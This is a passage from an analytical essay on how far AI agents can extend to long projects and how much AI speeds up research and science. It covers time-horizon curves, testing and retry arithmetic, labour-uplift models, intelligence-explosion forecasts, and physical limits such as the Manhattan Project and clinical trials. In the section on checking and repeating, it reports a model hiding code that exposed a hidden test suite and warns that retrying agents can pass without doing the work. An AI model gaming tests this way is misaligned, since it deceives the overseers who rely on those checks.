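Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If each task has its own constant hazard, four attempts at a one-hour task are as likely to all succeed as one attempt at a four-hour task with the same hazard. The task length at which all four attempts succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, no matter how much the tasks differ. In METR's data it is shorter only by a factor of about 2.4, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. In Zhao's framework this points to a rising hazard, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. The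 result could mean that agents get worse as they go, or just that longer tasks are harder from the start.

To separate these, Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of simple sums in which each step used the previous result. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps opened a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. A second small model's success rate on its first 48 steps fell by about 31 percentage points when the chain grew to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. These are weak models working on an artificial problem, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to frontier agents. But the result contradicts the assumption behind the 125 repetitions that an agent does a piece of work equally well whether the work stands alone or is part of something bigger.

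### Extending the formula to 1,000 hours

With a 16-hour horizon, a 1,000-hour project lasts 62.5 half-lives. Ord's formula gives a probability of success of 2^(−62.5), or about one in 6.5 billion billion. METR's logistic curve, with the same horizon and the slope that fits Opus 4.6 (a β of about 0.6), gives about 8%. Both curves give 50% at 16 hours, but they differ by a factor of more than 10^17 at 1,000 hours, and nobody has data at that length to choose between them.

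The tiny number is also misleading because it treats every error as final. In practice, agents can notice and repair errors, people can divide the work, and somebody can check each attempt and order another. Suppose that a project splits into 125 pieces of eight hours each. An agent with a 16-hour half-life gets each piece right with probability 2^(−1/2), or 71%. Suppose also that the agent redoes each piece until it passes a test. If the test is perfect and the attempts are independent, the project will eventually succeed. It takes 1.41 attempts per piece on average, or about 1,410 hours of work instead of 1,000.

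The quality of the test matters enormously, because a missed fault stays in the project:

| Faulty pieces that pass the test | Chance that all 125 pieces are right |
|---|---|
| All (no test) | About 1 in 6.5 billion billion |
| 1 in 10 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% |
| None | 100% |

Even if a test catches nine faults in ten, the project will almost certainly contain at least one that it missed. The table is too pessimistic about projects in which later work exposes some of these faults.

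Agents have become better at this kind of repair. Kwa and colleagues credited part of the growth in time horizons to models adapting to their mistakes, though agents in early 2025 still struggled when feedback was unclear. By 2026 agents with good feedback could recover from many mistakes, as when they repaired the Rust version of Bun. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the measured horizons would suggest. But both tasks were very well specified, and a C compiler is especially easy to test by compiling existing programs and checking whether they work.

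People seem to recover from errors better than the early agents did, but the evidence is ambiguous. Ord points out that METR's human testers succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. They may have corrected their own errors. But the group also mixed stronger and weaker testers, which would slow the decline even if nobody corrected anything.

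### When checking and repeating fail

The calculation with 125 pieces assumed a test that takes little effort to run. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, but much real work has no such scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. He estimates that METR's method would have given the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which are about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares estimates for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold. His METR figures are converted from a different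 index of AI ability, which adds uncertainty. Critics also note that if more than a fifth of requests in real work were impossible, no model would have an 80% horizon at all. Even so, conversion error alone can't easily explain a gap of 30-fold or more.

A test also has to be hard to cheat. In some of its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed the contents of a hidden test suite. An agent that retries a piece of a project until it passes has many chances to find a way to pass without doing the work.

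Late feedback can be as bad as none. Suppose a perfect test comes only after every c hours of work, and the agent has to redo the whole stretch if it fails. For a project of T hours, the expected amount of work is

W = T × 2^(c/h)

If an agent has a 16-hour half-life and its work is tested every 8 hours, a 1,000-hour project takes 1,410 hours. Testing every 40 hours raises that to about 5,700 hours, and testing every 100 hours raises it to about 76,000. An agent that can spot some of its own errors between tests would need less time. The total grows exponentially with the time between tests, which is why a compiler that reports an error within seconds helps so much more than a clinical trial that gives results after years.

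Retrying a task only helps if the next attempt might turn out differently. GPT-5 failed every time at about a third of METR's two-hour tasks, and a seventh attempt at those would probably have failed too. Zhao reports a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Suppose a project has 125 pieces, and 1% of all such pieces are of a kind the agent never gets right. The chance that the project contains none of them is 0.99^125, or 28%. If the share is 5%, the chance is about one in 600. Retrying would not get the agent past those pieces, but it could still succeed by changing the plan to avoid them, as human researchers often do.

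Testing the pieces also does not show whether the plan was right. A team could run every experiment on a drug perfectly and learn at the end that it had targeted the wrong protein. The Manhattan Project lost months this way. Its scientists worked on a gun-type plutonium bomb until 1944, when measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would start the chain reaction too early, and the laboratory had to reorganise around a different design. Trying several approaches at once gives some protection, and the project did this for uranium enrichment.

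Current training is less effective at teaching models to choose a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and it may take years before a research direction can be scored.

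### Dividing a project among many agents

A developer can run thousands of agents, so no single agent has to work for 1,000 hours. How much this helps depends on how cleanly the project can be split into independent parts. A project that splits cleanly is closer to METR's thousand maths problems than to a long task, and an agent with a modest time horizon might finish it. The translation of Bun by 64 agents was largely this kind of project.

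A less tidy project loses information at every handover. An agent that takes over the sixtieth piece knows only what the earlier agents wrote down, and they may not have recorded which approaches they tried and dropped, or why. It is in much the same position as the newcomers METR uses to time its tasks. Giving it the full history may not solve this, because Zhao's small models did worse on identical steps when their instructions were longer. A team has to decide how much to tell each agent, and telling it too little or too much can cause errors.

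Agents also interfere with one another's work, as when they erased each other's changes to Bun. A team of 64 agents has 2,016 pairs that might conflict, and a team of 10,000 has about 50 million, so large teams need rules or managers that keep most agents from affecting most others. Human organisations have the same problem, but agents work so fast that they can do a lot of damage before anybody notices.

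Copies of one model also tend to fail at the same things, so a copy asked to review another's work is likely to share some of its blind spots. The Bun reviewers saw only the changed code and none of the writer's reasoning, so the writer could not talk them into the same mistake. The compiler and tests provided checks that were independent of the model. A research team made up of one model's copies would need similar independent checks, such as experiments, different models or human experts.

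There is little evidence about how well large teams of agents do less testable work. Anthropic has run thousands of research agents in parallel, but the number of agents is weak evidence of how well they divide up a problem. METR's time horizons are also of little help, because the tasks in the original suite involved no interaction with other agents.

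## How faster researchers translate into faster progress

An AI can make researchers much faster without making their field progress much faster, because results also depend on experiments, equipment and the order in which discoveries have to come. People use "speed-up" for anything from a single task to a whole field, so two figures that seem to conflict often measure different things.

### Four meanings of "speed-up"

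The narrowest meaning of "speed-up" is the time saved on a task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The study did not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

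Output per researcher counts what each person produces, such as papers or lines of code. It can rise because AI saves time, but also because people do more of the tasks AI has made easier, or because AI writes more lines of code to do the same job.

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers, counting everything they do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days while one day passes outside. An uplift of 10 is worth more than ten times the staff, because a larger staff has to coordinate and can't start on a step until the one before it is finished. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

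The rate of progress is how fast a field's results improve. It rises by less than the labour uplift if the field also needs an input other than labour and the supply of that input stays the same.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made an argument about computers with many processors that works equally well for researchers. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by

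S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, her overall speedup, S, is 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even if the code appeared instantly, she would only be twice as fast, because the other half of her work would remain. In general, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of her original work time spent on tasks that AI speeds up.

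The law also implies that the 97% share Barnett and Gillen derive from a 30-fold speed-up is enough only if the AI's part of the work takes no time. If the AI works 100 times as fast as people, it has to do 97.6% of the work to speed the project up 30-fold, and the 2.4% that people still do takes up 71% of the shortened project's time. If the AI works 30 times as fast as people, it has to do all of the work.

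Amdahl's law assumes that a project's tasks stay the same. When code takes less time to write, researchers may write more of it and do less of something else, for example by testing ten versions of an idea instead of working out in advance which is best. The speedup would then be larger than the law predicts, though it would be smaller if AI creates new work, such as checking what the AI has done.

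### What it takes to double the pace of AI progress

A footnote in Anthropic's scaling policy defines doubling the rate of AI progress as making as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two. In its example, compute triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

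The footnote doesn't give the labour uplift this would require, but we can work it out with a few more assumptions. If AI speeds up research but compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81/3 = 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of algorithmic progress in one. In logarithms, which turn growth factors into sums, compute still contributes ln 3 while algorithms go from ln 3 to 3 ln 3, so algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double.

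Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, which use compute of their own. The simplest way to combine two inputs is what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

pace of algorithmic progress = L^a × E^(1 − a)

Here L is labour and E is experiment compute, each as a multiple of what the company would have had without AI, and a is the weight of labour. If labour and compute matter equally, a is 1/2. Tripling the pace with E unchanged then requires L^(1/2) = 3, so the company needs 9 times the labour it would have had without AI.

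| Labour uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 30 | 5.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 5.5 times |

On these assumptions, a labour uplift of 30 would speed up the field by much less than 30-fold. A 30-fold speed-up would take an uplift of about 3,500.

The growth rates in the footnote are illustrative, but realistic rates give similar answers. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the labour uplift needed to double overall progress is about 11 if algorithms improve threefold a year and 7 if they improve tenfold.

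The weight of labour matters more. In theory, a company that spends its money well divides it among inputs in proportion to their weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight, a, is 1/3 instead of 1/2, the necessary uplift in the footnote's example rises from 9 to 27.

Cotra did a similar calculation in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before. Under assumptions she considered reasonable, this implied that algorithmic progress was 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She lowered the bottom of the range to 2 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration, then squared the range to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

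### Ideas get harder to find

That range applies only at the moment when the pace changes. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Economists call this ideas getting harder to find, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of it in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort. AI companies used to make up for it by hiring people and buying compute at a fairly steady exponential rate. A company that has sped up runs out of easy ideas sooner, but its human workforce grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

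How quickly research effort has to rise to keep progress steady depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. As a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. One simple rule that fits these figures is that an algorithm ten times as efficient takes ten times as much effort to improve by another 1%.

Suppose a company uses a labour uplift of 4 to double the pace of its algorithmic progress, from threefold a year to ninefold. After five months its algorithms are 1.6 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so each further improvement takes 1.6 times the effort. If its experiment compute stays on the old trend, labour has to rise by a factor of 1.6 squared, or about 2.5. To keep the doubled pace, the company now needs an uplift of 4 × 2.5 = 10. If it had tripled the pace with an uplift of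 9, it would need an uplift of 56 after the same five months.

Cotra herself estimates an uplift of about 10 after several months of faster progress, though she says it could plausibly be substantially more or less. By the simple rule, 10 is at the low end.

### From merged code to labour uplift

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated labour uplift from output per researcher. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day (that is, added it to the company's shared programs) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI had not helped with anything else, and that a line of code was worth as much as before. Combining code and other work in a Cobb-Douglas function gives

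U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

where U is the uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that used to go into code.

Amdahl's law gave a speedup of only 1.8 when coding became eight times as fast, because it assumes that extra code can't make up for a shortage of other work. But if researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would have no use for eight times as much code. Even if coding were instant, they could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it, and they would then need only twice as much code. The eightfold increase in code is therefore evidence against fixed proportions, provided that people write code only when it helps their research.

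Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, using a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), σ. When σ is 0, code and other work are used in fixed proportions, and when it is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. For values between 0.5 and 2, the estimated uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), an eightfold increase in code output implies that AI has made coding about 23 times as fast and that researchers spend 17% of their time on it. If code is a good substitute (σ = 3), coding only has to be 4.2 times as fast, because researchers spend 95% of their time on it, and the uplift is 3.07. The estimates agree closely partly by luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8.

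When Kwa allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, and he settled on about 2.5. The result is more sensitive to β, which he set at one half because that was roughly the median among the people he asked. If code took up only a third of researchers' time, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would fall to 2. Kwa acknowledged that a thorough analysis should vary β. He also noted that the uplift would be higher if AI helped with other work. Making that work 1.3 times as fast would raise the Cobb-Douglas estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

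Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the inference. One argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it has very little value, then useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold, which makes the Cobb-Douglas estimate about 1.6. Kwa also thought code length mattered. In an earlier METR trial, ten programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6), and correcting for this lowers his estimate to about 2. But he doubted that length explained most of the increase, because Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level within two quarters, and AI was probably already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

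Another objection from readers is that much of the new code may serve products such as Anthropic's coding tool, which can help the business without advancing research. Managers can also see and reward lines of code more easily than good ideas. One programmer reported that agents let his team test product ideas faster, but that the team still found good ones about as often as before. All of this weakens Kwa's method, which depends on people dividing their time in whatever way is best for research. Figures that separate research code from product code would help.

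An uplift of 2.8 also has a modest effect on the field. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research and development 1.8 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling its overall pace. Kwa estimated that the pace would double at an uplift of about 3.5, but that figure is for a doubling of algorithmic progress. In the example from Anthropic's policy, algorithmic progress has to triple, which requires an uplift of 7.4 under the same formula.

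### Can more thinking replace experiments?

These estimates all let extra labour make up for a shortage of experiment compute, at least in part. If it can't, even an enormous uplift would do little. At one extreme is the Leontief function, in which labour and experiments have to come in fixed proportions and the scarcer one sets the pace. Cobb-Douglas lets extra labour help without limit, though each increase helps less than the one before. CES functions with σ between 0 and 1 lie between the two, and they put a ceiling on what labour can do alone. With equal weights and no extra experiment compute, algorithmic progress would speed up by these factors:

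| Type of function | Labour uplift of 9 | Labour uplift of 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| CES, σ = 0.8 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 3 | 10 | No limit |

At a σ of 0.5, no amount of thinking could triple algorithmic progress, so overall progress in Anthropic's example could not double without more compute. At a σ of 0.8, tripling algorithmic progress would take an uplift of about 14. These functions give very different results only for large uplifts, so experience with modest speed-ups is little help in deciding which is right.

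Many researchers expect compute to be a serious constraint. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine a sudden abundance of cognitive labour. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit on progress. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Spending patterns also suggest that experiments matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

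A counterargument is that AI companies had about a hundredth of today's compute three or four years ago, and extra researchers would surely have been useful even then. If so, the compute added since should leave room for far more labour now. This argument fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Researchers may learn nothing about a frontier training run from an experiment a billionth its size. In that case, companies need more compute every year just to keep experiments from becoming a bottleneck.

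Some evidence suggests that size matters in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, which estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for frontier ones. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a breakthrough that helps only at large scale. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets might overlook the next such idea, or be unable to confirm that it works. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

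In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

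Extra labour may also lead a company to buy more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would give Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. By Greenblatt's formula, if labour and compute rise by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a log scale. Tadepalli calculates that this lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. If the company bought the compute because AI had made it more useful, AI still indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. But the distinction between direct and indirect effects matters to regulators, because a limit on research compute could slow progress even if researchers kept getting faster.

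### When gains feed on themselves

Cunningham and colleagues show that, even if AI does all the research, whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how strong the loop is in which AI improves AI. I. J. Good had thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. If the absolute yearly improvement in efficiency then rises by more than 1%, growth speeds up on its own ("self-sustaining acceleration"). If it rises by exactly 1%, growth stays exponential, and if it rises by less, growth slows down.

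A small difference in how much efficiency gains raise the yearly improvement can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If the first tenfold improvement takes a year and each 1% gain in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by 1.2%, the next two tenfold improvements take about 7.6 and 4.8 months. If each 1% gain raises it by only 0.8%, they take about 19 and 30 months.

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues write it as a product of three quantities:

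return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is taken to be 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Based on past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points to the score, or about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The return to research, this 6.5 and the productivity gain from each additional point have to multiply to more than 1, so each point has to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research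 productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated, and conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

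This conclusion could easily change with different inputs. The 9% is an average over about a year and a half. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure is 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but one of the paper's estimates is tenfold. With that estimate, if research effort still grew only threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the necessary gain about 7%, less than the estimated 9%. However, the fourfold figure is for labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research effort only doubled, which is a gain of 4.4% a point.

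Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more confident about the loop. They argue from empirical evidence that if AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. Their argument is compatible with the loop having been too weak in mid-2026, since people were still doing part of the research then. METR (2026), which shares two authors with the other 2026 paper, lists several bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration early, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

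Later evidence has favoured those who expected faster progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's investigators at Anthropic saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted their analysis of the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

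Forecasters still disagree about how far this will go. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. By Amdahl's law, training as a whole becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect the largest early gains in work where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where checking takes more. A shortage of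 good training data could also end an acceleration, though Tom Davidson, in the Forethought discussion, thinks it would not. Economic growth helps sustain the acceleration, because better models bring in money for more chips and data, but this takes longer than changing an algorithm.

Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up other sciences by the same factor. The loop only needs models to get better at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that this ability could grow rapidly while broader abilities lag behind. Experiments in most other sciences also involve materials, animals or patients, and getting more of these is usually harder than getting more chips.

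## What limits the speed-up in laboratory and field science

Thinking is only part of a large scientific project. People also have to build equipment, grow cells, wait for results and get permission, and better planning does not make cells divide faster. How much AI can speed up a project depends on how much of the project is thinking, and on how much of the other work and waiting can be avoided through better thinking.

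### The cost of building the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, shows where the money went, using figures from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*:

| Part of the project | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium plants | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
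| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

About 73% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off purchases. If an AI had done all the work at Los Alamos and the rest of the budgeted research instantly and for free, it would have saved less than 8% of the money. That share is only a rough measure of what the project spent on thinking, because engineers also designed the factories and half of the Los Alamos money was for plant.

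An activity's share of the Manhattan Project's spending doesn't show its share of the project's time, because different activities ran in parallel. Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure* shows that spending peaked in mid-1944, about a year before the first test, while workers were still building the plants. The finishing date depended on the slowest chain of steps, which for the uranium bomb was producing the uranium in the factories. By early May 1945 the bomb was ready except for its uranium, and the last uranium component was not finished until late July, so designing the bomb in a day would have brought it forward very little. For the plutonium bomb, design and plutonium production finished at about the same time, so an instant design would have helped only if the plutonium had also come sooner.

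Better thinking could have saved much more by showing what not to build. The Manhattan Project paid for three kinds of uranium enrichment plant as well as the plutonium reactors, because nobody knew which would work. The enrichment plants cost about $1 billion, or 53% of the total. A team that knew in 1942 how to make a plutonium bomb work could have skipped them. But reasoning alone probably could not have shown how, because the design depended on measurements of plutonium, which first had to be made in a reactor.

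Wellerstein argues that industry also explains why Germany did not get the bomb. German physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but the country never came close to having an industrial programme. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the physical world sets limits but still expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He expects this from millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

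Amodei starts from the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a science may likewise be short of something other than intelligence. Its experiments may be slow, its data scarce, or the system it studies too chaotic to predict. Laws, ethics and physics also rule out some experiments. He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first. Over time, AI could find ways around some of them, for example by inventing a cell-culture test that replaces one in live animals.

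His estimate for biology rests on a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, which he thinks drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One reason is that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. And most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

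The CRISPR delay is good evidence that biology is sometimes short of ideas. However, it was picked from the successes, so we can't use it to estimate how many equally promising ideas failed in the laboratory. Making ten times as many discoveries also does not guarantee ten times as much progress. If these discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. If instead every advance needs equal amounts of accelerated and unaccelerated work, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that almost everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries.

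He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow one another and each takes a minimum time. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because running more projects in parallel produces more results even if no single project gets faster. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* examines his original target and concludes that reaching it will require much faster experiments and better data.

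### What would make a clinical trial shorter

New medicines must be tested in people, and Amodei attributes much of the slowness of these trials to weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so measuring its benefit takes a huge trial. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well and won approval in nine months. Amodei later speculated in an interview that trials might take one year with better drugs.

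Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. Better candidates would mean fewer failed trials, but each good drug would still need its own trial.

Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it in a rat model that predicts human responses unusually well, and 83.7% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage development. Even when a company expects a drug to work, it has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to show that the drug prevents fractures, which costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

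Both arguments are partly right, because an AI could make a drug more likely to work or make it work better, and only the second shortens the trial. A trial of this kind has to continue until enough patients have had a fracture. By a standard statistical formula, the number of fractures it needs is proportional to

1/(ln r)²

where r is the fracture rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. If the researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a drug that prevents a fifth of fractures (r = 0.8) needs about 630 of them. A drug that prevents half (r = 0.5) needs about 65. Suppose that 10,000 people take part, half of them on the drug, and that 1% of those without it have a fracture each year. The trial of the weaker drug would take about seven years, and the trial of the stronger one a little over ten months.

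A much better drug could bring a trial down to about a year, even for a disease with rare events. But researchers may have to follow patients for longer to find slow side effects, and recruiting 10,000 people also takes time. The COVID vaccine trials collected enough cases quickly because infections were so common, an advantage that most drugs lack.

### Why faster research may not mean faster progress

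In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor question whether producing research faster helps at all. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while most measures of progress stayed flat or fell. They argue that current efforts to speed up science miss the bottleneck, which may be scientists' attention. Nobody can read more than a small share of the new papers, and unfamiliar ideas get lost among them. AI could also add errors. Before chatbots became common, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

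Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the measures of progress are rough. By one citation-based measure, AlphaFold is not disruptive. An AI that can read every paper would also be less limited by attention than human scientists are, but the people who decide what to fund and what to believe would still be limited by it.

Their argument about experiments is harder to answer. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they write that going beyond existing human knowledge will probably take experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy. They say the social costs of these experiments set "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition". They think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. Skipping the experiments is risky because a system that works in development can fail in use. A commercial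 tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities grow quickly. It argues that earlier technology has already sped up many of the steps AI is now used for, so those steps are rarely what holds a field back. The bottlenecks usually involve regulation and other outside constraints.

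Since Amodei also counts experiments and regulation among the limits, the disagreement is mostly about how fast AI can get around them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that truly convincing simulations of the real world would count strongly against a speed limit, as would AI that learned from games and then did well on open-ended tasks. Cotra replies that cautious adopters determine when AI reaches the last job in the economy, but not when it first has explosive effects. She adds that regulation will not hold back harmful uses the way it holds back helpful ones. If so, the rules on clinical trials will delay new medicines more than they delay misuse.

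### Laboratories run by AI

AI now does some experimental work by controlling robots. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google prototype in which an agent designs molecules, plans experiments for a liquid-handling robot, reads the results and revises its next designs. The software tracks the state of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each well. Before sending a command, it checks for problems such as a collision or the wrong container.

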